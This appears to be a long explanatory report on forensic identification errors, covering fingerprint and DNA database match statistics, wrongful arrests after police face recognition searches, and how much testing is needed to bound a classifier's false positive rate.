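The examiners also gave weight to much smaller details, such as pores and dots between the ridges. None of these corresponded to anything on Daoud's finger. Wieners had found one pair of dots very persuasive, but they appeared on only one of Mayfield's recorded prints and were missing from a flat print of the same finger taken the same day.

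Under FBI rules, a single unexplained difference ruled out a match. The examiners had an explanation for every difference, and each was plausible on its own. But if a match needs five independent explanations and each is 80% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is only about a third. The Inspector General concluded that the examiners should have been as sure of each explanation as they claimed to be of the match.

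The laboratory could have caught the mistake in April, when Spain disagreed, but it did not ask a fresh examiner to look. The Inspector General found that the examiners had not known Mayfield's religion when they made the match. By April they had learned of it and of his link to the convicted terrorist, which probably made them slower to reconsider. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the match had been to someone without such a background.

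Several fingerprint experts on a panel the FBI convened thought that knowing Green's conclusion had tainted the later examinations. The Inspector General found no compelling evidence of this, partly because Moses, who was under no pressure from FBI colleagues, had also agreed with Green. That argument is weak, because Moses knew the FBI's conclusion too, and he later described the moment when his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". Nobody outside Spain examined the print without knowing what the FBI had concluded, so we can't tell from this case whether a blind check would have caught the error.

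In 2010, the psychologist Itiel Dror and the legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin argued that database searches had changed fingerprint work but that examiners had not adapted their methods. As with faces, a search selects people because their prints resemble the one being searched, and Dror and Mnookin pointed out that nobody had properly studied how often a search finds a close match by chance. An examiner should therefore require more agreement between the prints when a candidate comes from a search than when a suspect was identified in another way.

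### What the FBI changed

The FBI reworked its procedures after the Inspector General made 18 recommendations. The office's follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), describes the new rules:

- Examiners must record what they see in the crime-scene print before they look at any candidate, and must mark anything they notice later on a separate photograph.
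- An examiner who explains away a difference needs physical evidence for the explanation, such as misaligned ridges that indicate a second touch.
- When a case depends on a single print, another examiner checks it without knowing the first one's conclusion. This examiner works from photographs instead of the search screen, so as not to learn that the computer proposed the candidate.
- Examiners no longer testify that they are 100% certain.

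The FBI also sends the blind checkers single prints that an examiner has excluded or found inconclusive, so that the checkers do not assume every print they receive is a match. Stewart and Kukucka proposed something similar for face searches. Sending these extra prints takes time, so the laboratory gave up a plan to add specially prepared decoy prints.

The FBI re-examined earlier cases in which a search had led to an identification from a single print and found no false matches, according to slides published by NIST. By 2011 the laboratory said it had not issued a report containing a known error since the Mayfield case. Other errors could have gone undetected, because the Mayfield error came to light when another country's police, who had the same print, found the man who left it, and that rarely happens.

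The reforms changed how examiners judge candidate prints but could not make those prints less similar to the one being searched. By 2011 the FBI held prints from 67.2 million people in its criminal file and 26.3 million in its civil file, about twice the 2004 total, so a search should find about twice as many close non-matches.

### The random match probability

DNA analysts can calculate how rare the matching features are, which fingerprint examiners can't do. A forensic DNA profile records the length of short repeated sequences at a set of places on the chromosomes, called markers or loci. A person has two copies of each marker, one from each parent. Laboratories estimate from population samples how common each pair of lengths is, then multiply these frequencies together. The multiplication is valid if the markers vary independently, and analysts usually make a small correction because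 the markers aren't perfectly independent.

The result is the random match probability, p, the chance that a randomly chosen person unrelated to the source would have the same profile. It resembles a false match rate, but applies to one particular profile rather than to an average pair of people. For example, if one person in 13 shares the profile's lengths at any given marker, six markers give a p of one in 4.8 million and ten give one in 138 billion.

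A DNA search of N people returns, on average, N × p coincidental matches if the person who left the DNA is not among them, just as a face search returns N × FMR strangers. This number can be large when a profile has few markers, as two well-known cases show.

In 1999, British police arrested Raymond Easton for a burglary in Bolton, about 200 miles from his home in Swindon. He had advanced Parkinson's disease and could not drive, but his DNA matched the crime-scene profile at six markers. A retest at ten markers cleared him. *Cold Case Hits Use Vastly Exaggerated DNA "Match" Statistics*, in Prison Legal News, gives the random match probability as one in 37 million and the chance of a coincidental match across the whole database as one in 57, which implies that the database held about 650,000 profiles.

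The chance of a coincidental match was one in 57 for a single search. If police had run 1,000 such searches for people who weren't in the database, about 18 would have returned somebody by coincidence. Britain also had nearly 60 million people, so on average one or two other people shared any profile as rare as this one. Easton's illness and distance from the crime were therefore strong evidence that the match was a coincidence, and the police gave them too little weight.

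The American case concerned the killing of Diana Sylvester, a 22-year-old nurse, in San Francisco in 1972. In 2004 a search of California's database of offenders matched DNA from the scene to John Puckett, a 70-year-old with a history of rape. The sample had badly deteriorated, and there was no other physical evidence, according to a news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. The laboratory had recovered the equivalent of five and a half markers, when 13 were standard, and the random match probability was one in 1.1 million. The jury convicted Puckett without hearing that the search had covered 338,711 people.

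*DNA's Dirty Little Secret* (Type Investigations, 2010) puts "the actual chance of a false match" in Puckett's case at one in three, which needs two corrections. First, as Ayres and Nalebuff point out in *The Rule of Probabilities*, 338,711 divided by 1.1 million is 0.31, the average number of coincidental matches. The chance of at least one is about 27%. Second, that figure counts every profile in the database, including those of women and of people who were children in 1972 or not yet born, whom police would have ruled out immediately. The chance that a search would coincidentally return a plausible suspect was therefore lower than 27%, although nobody can say by how much without knowing the ages of the people on file.

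Such figures are also easy to misread in the other direction. The analyst testified, correctly, that the profile would occur at random in about one in 1.1 million unrelated white Americans. A newspaper article later reported that jurors had heard there was only a one-in-1.1-million chance that the match was a coincidence. *Good point bad math DNA database* (2013) explains that the analyst gave the chance that an innocent person would match, while the newspaper reported the chance that a person who matches is innocent. Lawyers call this confusion the prosecutor's fallacy. Puckett died before a court heard his appeal.

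### The matching pairs in Arizona

In 2001 an analyst at Arizona's state crime laboratory noticed that two apparently unrelated offenders had the same profile at nine of 13 markers. The usual calculation gave a chance of one in 113 billion for such a match. A later search of all 65,493 profiles in the state database found 122 pairs that matched at nine markers and 20 that matched at ten. Defence lawyers argued that the calculation must be badly wrong.

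Counting the pairs removes most of the surprise. A database of 65,493 people contains about 2.14 billion pairs, by the same N(N − 1)/2 rule as in a search for duplicate enrolments. Each pair could also match in 715 ways, because a match on any nine of the 13 markers counted. The table assumes a 1 in 13 chance that two strangers agree at any one marker, which is roughly typical.

| What is compared | Expected coincidental matches |
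|---|---|
| One nine-marker profile with one stranger | 1 in 10.6 billion |
| One nine-marker profile with all 65,493 people | 1 in 162,000 |
| Every pair in the database, at nine markers chosen in advance | 0.2 |
| Every pair in the database, at exactly nine markers out of 13, whichever they are | 105 |

The search found 122 pairs, close to the expected 105. A police search compares one profile with everyone, so the relevant figure is one in 162,000. The 122 pairs are therefore not evidence that such a search would often return the wrong person.

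The simple model does worse at ten markers, where it predicts three or four pairs and the search found 20. Relatives are the most likely explanation. Siblings match at many markers because they inherit DNA from the same parents, and the closest pairs in the Arizona database were siblings. A few related pairs among billions hardly affect the number of pairs that match at fewer markers, but they make up most of the pairs that match at many. Random match probabilities apply to unrelated people, so they are much lower than the chance that a suspect's brother would match.

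### Two answers to the weight of a database match

Statisticians disagreed for years about what an expert should tell a court when police found the suspect by searching a database. In 1996 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended multiplying the random match probability by the number of profiles searched. This changes Puckett's one in 1.1 million to about one in three. Statisticians commonly make the same kind of correction when a researcher tries many hypotheses and reports only the one that fitted. According to Type Investigations, the FBI's DNA advisory board endorsed the same formula, but the court barred Puckett's lawyers from mentioning the result.

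Anders Stockmarr, a Danish statistician, defended the multiplication in 1999. He compared the hypothesis that the DNA came from someone in the database with the hypothesis that it came from someone outside it. If the search returns exactly one match, the evidence favours a source in the database by a factor of 1 / (N × p). For Puckett that factor is about 3.

David Balding and Peter Donnelly had reached the opposite conclusion in 1996. They compared the hypothesis that the matching person is the source with the hypothesis that somebody else is. A search that returns one match also excludes everyone else in the database, and each exclusion removes a possible alternative. If M people could have left the DNA, all equally likely, and the database holds N of them, the likelihood ratio is:

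(1 / p) × (M − 1) / (M − N)

The second fraction is never below 1, so a match found by searching is slightly stronger evidence against that person than the same match from testing a single suspect. Donnelly and the law professor Richard Friedman later set out the argument for lawyers, contrasting searches with cases in which other evidence has already led police to the suspect, who therefore starts with a much higher prior. The overall case against a person found only by searching is weaker because there is less other evidence, even though the DNA evidence is at least as strong.

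Suppose 10,000 people could have committed a crime, all are equally likely at the start, and one person in 1,000 has the profile. The table shows what follows if a search returns exactly one match.

| People searched (N) | Coincidental matches if the source is not among them (N × p) | Stockmarr's ratio: source in the database or outside it | Balding and Donnelly's ratio: this person or someone else | Probability that the matching person is the source |
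|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,111 | 10% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.2 | 2,000 | 17% |
| 9,000 | 9 | 0.11 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 | Infinite | 100% |

With 1,000 people searched, the two ratios are 1 and 1,111, yet they lead to the same probability because they start from different priors. Before the search, the chance that the source was somewhere in the database was 10%, and a ratio of 1 leaves it there. The chance that the source was this particular person was one in 10,000, and a ratio of 1,111 raises it to 10%. In general, multiplying either ratio by its own prior odds gives odds of 1 / ((M − N) × p), which is one divided by the expected number of matching people outside the database.

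Jurors can therefore misread the numbers in opposite ways. A juror who hears that a search of 9,000 people would return nine coincidental matches may dismiss the evidence, although the matching person has an even chance of being the source. As the database grows, the expected number of coincidental matches rises, but so does the probability that the only person who matches is the source, because fewer people remain unchecked. Once the database contains everyone, that person must be the source, barring a laboratory error. A juror who hears "one in a thousand" without any adjustment may instead conclude that the suspect is 99.9% likely to be guilty, when the correct figure in a search of 1,000 people is 10%.

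Most real cases resemble the top rows, because police databases hold a small part of the population that might have committed a crime. The excluded people then make little difference, so the probability depends mainly on M × p, the expected number of other possible culprits who would match. For Puckett, if 100,000 other men could have killed Sylvester and all were equally likely, the probability that he was the source would be 92%. It would be 52% with a million other men and 18% with five million. His record of rape made him a likelier culprit than the average man, so the true figure was higher for any given pool. But the jury had to judge this without knowing that it was the main question. One juror said later that the one-in-three figure "would have changed a lot of things".

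American courts have mostly allowed experts to give the unadjusted random match probability. The California Supreme Court did so in *People v. Nelson*, where a search of about 184,000 profiles had identified a man in an old murder case. Adjusting for the size of the database would hardly have mattered there, because the random match probability was about one in 950 sextillion, and multiplying it by the number of profiles still gives about one in five quintillion. Kaye (2008), in *Rounding Up the Usual Suspects*, agrees with the outcome of these rulings but criticises judges for avoiding the statistical debate.

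The choice does matter for a partial profile. Ayres and Nalebuff argue that Puckett's jurors should have heard both numbers, the one in 1.1 million and the 338,711 people searched, and that juries need the probability that the defendant is the source. Courts are wary of that probability because calculating it requires choosing a prior. It would be simpler to tell the jury how many other men in the area at the time would be expected to match. With an estimate of about one other man per million, jurors could give the DNA evidence its proper weight and judge the rest of the case themselves.

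### More markers

Laboratories have since made coincidental matches between full profiles extremely rare by testing more markers. Britain went from six markers to ten in 1999 and to 16 in 2014. The United States went from 13 to 20 in 2017. If unrelated people match at a given marker in one of 13 comparisons, each added marker cuts the false match rate 13-fold. The table shows the effect in a database of 20 million unrelated people.

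| Markers | Random match probability | Coincidental matches per search | Matching pairs in the whole database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 in 4.8 million | 4 | 41 million |
| 10 | 1 in 138 billion | 1 in 6,900 | 1,450 |
| 13 | 1 in 303 trillion | 1 in 15 million | 0.7 |
| 20 | 1 in 19 sextillion | 1 in 950 trillion | 1 in 95 million |

Extra markers also cause almost no misses when the sample is good. Two full profiles from the same person agree at every marker, so a laboratory can require agreement at 20 as easily as at ten. When a sample is poor, requiring more markers does cause misses. Law Officer's *The DNA Database Problem* explains that American laboratories needed results at ten or more markers to search the national database, although a state might accept fewer. Such a minimum, which Puckett's profile would not have met, works like a threshold that rises with the size of the gallery,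 but it leaves badly damaged samples unsearched.

A random match probability measures only the chance of a coincidental match. Identical twins share a profile however many standard markers are tested, and a laboratory can mix up or contaminate its samples. In 2011, British police charged Adam Scott, of Exeter, with a rape in Manchester after a laboratory contaminated the evidence with his DNA. Once the chance of coincidence falls to one in a billion, laboratory mistakes are a far more likely cause of a false match. Testing more markers on a contaminated sample would only confirm the false match.

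When Easton protested, the laboratory could go back to the same sample and test four more DNA markers. These were independent of the six used in the search, so they could contradict the match. A face in a security-camera image offers no unused, independent features to test, because the algorithm has already used the whole visible face to produce its score.

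## What went wrong in the arrests that followed face recognition searches?

In at least 15 American cases, police arrested the wrong person after a face recognition search without finding solid evidence beyond the resemblance. Most of the public detail comes from lawsuits, which give the plaintiffs' side. The four people below were innocent, but courts have not tested many of the details of their cases.

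### Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The shop's cameras filmed him from above, in poor light, with a baseball cap shading his face. Five months later, a detective sent a still from the video to the Michigan State Police, who searched about 49 million photographs. The search returned 243 candidates, and Argueta and colleagues report that the examiner chose the ninth, an expired driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams.

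According to the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other lawyers filed for Williams, the examiner's report gave Detroit police no score and none of the other candidates. It included a warning in capital letters that the result was only a lead and not probable cause, the level of evidence that American law requires for an arrest.

A salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but Shinola did not want to make its employees appear in court. The detective then in charge instead showed a photo line-up to a security contractor who had seen the thief only in the same video. Another detective had told the contractor that face recognition had already produced a match. She compared the line-up with a still from the video that she had brought with her and picked Williams.

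The detective requested a warrant the same day without disclosing any of this. Police arrested Williams in January 2020 in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. He had been driving home from work, outside Detroit, at the time of the theft, but nobody had checked. Police had also linked a number plate to the thief through other shop thefts, and it had no connection to Williams.

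Michigan also had a newer licence photograph of Williams, which did not come up as a likely match, and nobody followed this up. Bhatta and colleagues' method treats that pattern, in which one photograph of a person ranks high and the others don't, as a sign that the person is not the one being searched for.

### Porcha Woodruff

In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking. A face recognition search with a still from security video had returned an old booking photograph of her. According to Argueta and colleagues, the police left the booking photograph out of the line-up and used an old licence photograph, although a newer one existed. The victim picked her from the line-up.

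This witness, unlike the contractor in the Williams case, had seen the culprit. But the line-up showed Woodruff as she had looked years earlier, so it could not show how she differed from the culprit at the time of the crime. Most obviously, she was eight months pregnant, while Biometric Update's *Black woman matched by facial recognition alleges police misconduct in lawsuit* reports that the person on the video was not visibly pregnant. Police held her for 11 hours, and she needed treatment for dehydration afterwards. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. Argueta and colleagues cite a 2025 news report that she lost her lawsuit against the police.

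### Robert Dillon

In November 2023 a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. An officer photographed the security video with a phone as it played on a computer screen. The face in those photos is in shadow and turned away, but they were apparently the images used in the face recognition search, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) on behalf of Robert Dillon.

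A sergeant in the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office reported that Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers, was "a 93% match on facial features". Dillon's lawyers don't identify the database, but one system available to the sheriff's office, FACES, held more than 38.5 million mugshots and licence photographs in 2022.

When the investigator phoned, Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The restaurant's manager, who had been busy with other duties during the incident, had told police that the man was a regular customer. Two months later she picked Dillon from a line-up and wrote that she was 100% sure. Police never showed the girl any photographs. A search of number-plate cameras found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the crime.

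The warrant application included the 93% and the manager's choice, but left out the phone call, the number-plate search and that the suspect was a regular customer. The last omission matters most. The manager's identification was credible mainly because she knew the suspect as a regular, and someone who lived 300 miles away could hardly have been one.

Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and he spent a night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026).

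### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in North Dakota. Fargo police searched for her with face recognition and got a possible match to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July while she was looking after four young children.

Lipps spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota, where she stayed in custody until Christmas Eve. She got out only after her lawyer produced bank records showing she was more than 1,200 miles from the thefts. By then she had lost her home, her car and her dog, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). In September 2026 she sued the city and a detective for $10 million.

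Her lawyers allege that the probe was the photograph on the fake card, not an image from the bank's cameras, and that the detective did not disclose this. If a fake card carries a stolen photograph, even a correct match leads to an innocent person. Her lawyers also say that police in neighbouring West Fargo considered the result insufficient for charges.

### What the cases have in common

The searches in the Williams and Dillon cases used pictures that a reviewer could have rejected at a glance. An investigative search returns its closest candidates however poor the probe image is, so neither the detective nor the witness learned that the person pictured might not be in the database. In each case, the police then treated the candidate as a suspect and either sought confirmation from a witness or apparently sought none.

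James Craig, Detroit's police chief when Williams was arrested, guessed informally that face recognition used alone would misidentify people 96% of the time. At that error rate, a line-up would add little. If a witness's choice multiplies the odds by 2.7, as in the line-up experiment with the largest gallery, the chance that a lead is right rises only from 4% to about 10%.

Police had time to make the missing checks. Ten months passed between the search and the arrest in the Williams case, and eight in the Dillon case. Obtaining an employer's records, a phone's location or a bank statement would have taken far less time.

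The magistrates who signed the warrants could not make up for these gaps because the applications did not mention them. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* reports that Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in jail after a false match by Maryland police, who hid their use of face recognition from the court.

### Would a threshold have prevented them?

In the table, "not stated" means that the complaint or news account gives no figure.

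| Person arrested | Photographs searched | What the search returned | Score given to the investigator | Would a threshold have stopped the lead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | About 49 million | 243 candidates, ninth chosen | None | Probably |
| Woodruff | Not stated | An old booking photograph | Not stated | Unknown |
| Dillon | Not stated; 38.5 million if FACES | Full list not disclosed | "93% match" | Only if set above his score |
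| Lipps | Not stated | A possible match | Not stated | Unknown |

Williams's arrest is the clearest case for a threshold. Eight photographs scored higher than his, so any threshold low enough to return him would have returned those too. Scores between strangers also fall when the probe image is poor. At a threshold that returns someone in only one non-mated search in a thousand, the list would probably have been empty. An empty list would have done the investigation little harm, since the police had other leads. But the same threshold might have excluded the real thief if his photograph was in the database.

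Dillon's 93% score is not enough to judge how strong the match was, because nobody has published the false match rate for that score. As his lawyers point out, it does not mean there was a 93% chance that the pictures show the same man. Even if only one in 10 million comparisons between strangers scored that high, a search of 38.5 million photographs would return about four strangers on average.

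A threshold might not have helped Lipps. If the probe was a sharp identity photograph, a close look-alike could have scored as high as a true match.

In an older case, from 2015, detectives in Jacksonville, Florida, searched the face recognition system FACES with a poor photograph of a man who had sold $50 worth of crack cocaine. The software indicated low confidence in the match to Willie Allen Lynch, but an analyst still sent his photograph and criminal history to officers as the likely seller. A score threshold could have blocked that lead. Lynch disputes the match, but he could not get the records he needed to test it.

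A rule requiring evidence that didn't depend on the suspect's face would probably have prevented all four arrests, whatever the scores were. Investigators could have followed it without knowing the scores, which in most of these cases they either didn't have or couldn't interpret.

### Why nobody knows the true number

The count of 15 known wrongful arrests comes from the ACLU complaint of July 2026. In more than half of these cases, a witness picked the innocent person from a line-up. The ACLU represents several of the people arrested and campaigns for limits on the technology, so it has an interest in publicising such cases, but it also has more reason than anyone else to look for them. No official body is known to keep a count.

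The complaint's list of cases is already incomplete. It does not include Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom Kentucky police arrested over a cheque fraud, or a man named Killinger, whom police arrested in Reno, Nevada. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer who arrested Killinger testified in January 2026 that such an arrest needed corroboration and that this one had none.

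Cases also take a long time to become public. The complaint gives the dates of arrest and first public report for 12 people, and for half of them the gap was 11 months or more. Christopher Gatlin's arrest in St Louis took more than three years to become public, and Kimberlee Williams's took nearly five. So some arrests from 2025 and 2026 have probably not been reported yet.

Other mistakes may never become public. ACLU (2024), a court brief in Woodruff's case, cites a *Washington Post* investigation that found police seldom disclose their use of face recognition. A defendant who doesn't know about the search can't challenge it. Someone with no alibi may plead guilty, and someone police question and release has little reason to sue. The people in the known cases could often prove where they had been, so they are an unrepresentative sample.

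The number of searches is unknown. At least 196 agencies had access to the Florida system alone in 2022, and American police aren't all required to report their searches. The 15 known wrongful arrests could have come from a few thousand searches that led to an arrest or from hundreds of thousands, so they can't be turned into an error rate. The true number of wrongful arrests is also higher than 15.

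### The police reply

Police forces generally blame individual officers. Craig told Detroit's police oversight board that the Williams investigation was "clearly sloppy". The sheriff of Pinellas County, who runs FACES, was a defendant in Dillon's original lawsuit but not in the amended one. The sheriff's office told ABC News that results are "never 'matches'", that its training makes this clear, and that liability rests solely with any officer who makes an arrest because of a result.

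Officers ignored written rules in some cases. Jacksonville Beach's policy called search results "strictly investigative leads". Detroit banned face recognition for non-violent thefts three months before Williams's arrest, but the police still acted on the old warrant.

But individual misconduct is only part of the explanation. Detroit had no policy on face recognition when it ran the Williams search, and Lipps's lawyers say that Fargo had none in 2025. After Woodruff sued, Detroit's next chief, James White, said that a supervisor had reviewed the case and that officers had followed proper procedure, which would mean that the procedure allowed the arrest.

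A rule that a match is "only a lead" is also easy to satisfy on paper. The detectives in the Williams and Dillon cases followed the match with a line-up, which looked like corroboration. Jacksonville Beach's policy didn't explain what else an officer had to find.

Police also argue that face recognition solves crimes, and London's live cameras have led to hundreds of arrests. Those cameras use a strict threshold, and the officer can question the person and check their identity before deciding whether to make an arrest, whereas the American cases involved searches of huge databases with single images. Solving crimes is a good reason to run such searches, but it doesn't justify arresting someone before checking the lead.

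Requiring corroboration has a drawback. In an Ohio murder case, police used a face recognition result to obtain a search warrant and found evidence in the suspect's house. The trial judge threw out that evidence because the warrant was invalid, and prosecutors appealed, according to the ACLU of Ohio, which supports the ruling. If the suspect is guilty, the weak warrant could let a killer go free. Police could reduce that risk by looking for other evidence before they apply for a warrant.

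### New rules on arrests

Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024, paying him $300,000 without admitting liability, according to the Associated Press (2024). Detroit police may no longer hold a line-up based solely on a face recognition lead, and examiners must tell detectives, courts and lawyers what makes a search less reliable, according to the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*.

According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the settlement also requires independent, reliable evidence linking a suspect to the crime before police can make an arrest, and an audit of every case since 2017 in which they used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. The court can enforce the agreement for four years, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

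Indiana's law against line-ups based on face recognition alone contains a similar restriction. Argueta and colleagues date the law to 2026, but the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 July 2025.

The committee version of the Indiana General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 141* (2025) addresses several of the failures in these cases. It requires that the person running the line-up not know who the suspect is. The other faces must resemble the witness's description of the culprit, which makes it harder for a look-alike to stand out. The suspect's photograph must be recent, which would have ruled out the one that Detroit used for Woodruff.

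The bill also has gaps. It doesn't specify how much other evidence police need. It defines an eyewitness as anyone whose identification by sight may be relevant to a case, which seems broad enough to include a contractor who has only watched the video. A defendant can use a breach of the rules to argue that the witness was mistaken, but the breach doesn't automatically exclude the identification. Because the bill regulates line-ups, it doesn't cover arrests made without one.

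Osorio's arrest seems to have been of that kind. In August 2024 a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, and a detective ran a search with a still from the bank's camera. According to *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man*, in the newsletter Uniting Now (2026), the software returned an old booking photograph of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and another man's Facebook profile. If that is right, at least one of the two results was wrong, and the detective could not tell which from the search alone. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank.

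On 6 November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, allowed Osorio's lawsuit against the detective to proceed. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established law. The detective denies wrongdoing, and no court has yet decided whether Osorio's account is true.

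The judge found "good reason" to believe that the court would have refused the warrant if it had received a full account of how the detective identified Osorio. That reasoning could help Dillon, whose lawyers also complain of omissions, although a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts.

The ruling concerns a match with no corroboration, so it doesn't settle whether a line-up built around the match counts as corroboration. Detroit and Indiana have decided that such a line-up doesn't count. At least 20 other US jurisdictions have banned police use of face recognition and a few states restrict it, but in most places an officer can still present the software's match and a witness's agreement with it as two separate pieces of evidence.

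## How much testing does a classifier need before it is switched on?

The cost rule and a cap on FPIR both depend on measured error rates. Those rates can be misleading if the test includes too few searches, uses too small a gallery or uses better images than the police will have. The test may also leave out the reviewer, whose mistakes matter as much as the software's.

### What a test with no errors shows

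Suppose a laboratory runs n independent non-mated searches and none of them returns anyone. If the true FPIR is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives satisfies:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

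p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 searches without an error. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, a 2016 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), used bounds of this kind. It said that telling a jury the error rate was 0% after 100 error-free tests would be misleading, and that the jury should hear it could be as high as 3%. The bound means that if the true rate were above 3%, fewer than one in 20 sets of 100 searches would be error-free. It does not mean that there is a 5% chance of a rate above 3%.

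The table gives the number of independent non-mated searches needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is below a cap. Each false positive in the test raises that number.

| False positives in the test | Upper bound on FPIR | Searches needed for a cap of 1% | For a cap of 0.1% | For a cap of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
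| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,050 | 10,500 | 105,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 1,700 | 17,000 | 170,000 |

An agency can work out how large a test it needs from its own caseload. If it will accept one false result in every K non-mated searches, the test needs about 3K non-mated searches with no false results. British forces run about 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database. If half were non-mated and the police would accept one false result a month, the test would need 37,500 non-mated searches with no false results.

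### Ten photographs of the same person

At a threshold of 0.90, the National Physical Laboratory found no false positives in 3,914 non-mated searches with the database's software. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the false positive rate is 0.08%. But the searches weren't independent, because the photographs came from 401 volunteers, about ten each. If one picture of a volunteer resembles a stranger in the gallery, their other pictures probably do too. Counting each volunteer as a single trial gives a bound of 3/401, or 0.75%.

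The repetition roughly doubled the standard error. At a threshold of 0.80, the laboratory reports a standard error of 0.5 percentage points for the FPIR of 2.7%, whereas 3,914 independent searches would have given about 0.26 points. About 1,050 independent searches would give a standard error of 0.5 points, so ten photographs of one volunteer provided only as much information as two or three photographs of different people. On that basis, the bound at 0.90 is about 0.3%.

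The repetition may matter more at 0.90 than at 0.80, because the false positives that remain at a high threshold tend to come from a few people with close look-alikes. But FPIR at 0.90 can't be higher than at 0.85, where the laboratory measured 0.2%. The true rate is therefore unlikely to be near 0.75%, but 0.08% is too optimistic as an upper bound.

The bounds are much weaker for each demographic group. The test included 60 Black women and produced no false positives among them at a threshold of 0.90. If each woman counts once, that result is compatible with an FPIR of up to 5%. Even if all their photographs were independent, the bound would be about 0.5%. Showing that FPIR was below 0.1% in each of six groups would take 3,000 volunteers per group, or 18,000 in total, with no false positives.

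Few agencies could recruit that many people. NIST uses existing police and border records instead, which let it run 331,254 non-mated searches in 2018. But such records contain duplicate identities.

### From the test gallery to the national one

The laboratory searched about 180,000 images, but the Police National Database holds about 19 million, roughly 106 times as many. If FPIR follows the binomial formula, the rate for the larger gallery is one minus the chance that searches of 106 galleries of the test's size would all produce no false matches.

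| Threshold | FPIR measured with 180,000 images | FPIR projected for 19 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0%, with a bound of 0.08% to 0.75% | Anything up to 8%, or up to 55% with the cautious bound |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 19% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 94% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | Almost 100% |

These projections are only an illustration. They assume that the police images are comparable to the laboratory's, that one average false match rate applies to everyone, and that the software doesn't adjust its scores to the gallery. The measured 0.2% is also rounded, and rounding alone could put the projected 19% anywhere between 15% and 23%.

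Police figures suggest that the projection is too high. In 2024, before chiefs raised the threshold, 56% of searches produced a potential match. If the threshold was about 0.80 and FPIR was 94%, at least 94% of searches should have produced one. Poor police images would explain part of the gap, because strangers' scores fall with image quality. The software may also adjust its scores, or the 56% may count only candidates a reviewer had accepted. The formula therefore can't give the police's actual FPIR, but it shows that a rate measured on 180,000 images may be far too low for 19 million.

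Running the test on the real database would settle the question. At the rate British forces already search, the laboratory's 3,914 non-mated searches would take less than five days. The police would first have to check that none of the volunteers had a custody photograph. An easier option is to repeat the test with galleries of, for example, 20,000, 60,000 and 180,000 images. If FPIR rises in proportion to gallery size, the formula probably applies. If it stays flat, the software is adjusting its scores.

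An error rate can mislead when it is quoted without the gallery size, the number of records searched. Cuellar and colleagues conclude that face recognition is more accurate than many traditional forensic methods. They compare its false positive rate of 0.0001% on good images with a rate of 0.1% for fingerprint examination. The face recognition rate, one in a million, is typical of single comparisons between two faces. If that is what it measures, a search of 19 million records would return about 19 strangers. The fingerprint rate comes from a much harder test, in which examiners judged prints that a database search had already picked out as similar.

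### Laboratory, scenario and operational tests

ISO/IEC 19795, the international standard for testing biometric systems, distinguishes three kinds of test.

| Type | What the testers run | What it measures well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology evaluation (laboratory) | Stored images through the software | TPIR and FPIR, with every algorithm facing the same images | Cameras, operators and the images police really have |
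| Scenario evaluation | A complete system in a simulated setting, with volunteers | The effect of cameras, lighting and movement, with known answers | People who don't know or don't want to be on camera |
| Operational evaluation | The live system with the people who normally meet it | Workload, false alerts and what officers do with a match | Most misses, because nobody knows who walked past |

The National Physical Laboratory's 2025 test, which it describes as a technology evaluation, used photographs with about 200 pixels between the eyes. In an experiment by Pangelinan and colleagues, a fixed threshold failed on blurred and shrunken images, some with only five or six pixels between the eyes. PCAST says that test samples should match the quality of those in real cases, which for this software would mean stills from doorbells, dashcams and shop cameras. Testers could film volunteers with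 such cameras and would still know who was in each image.

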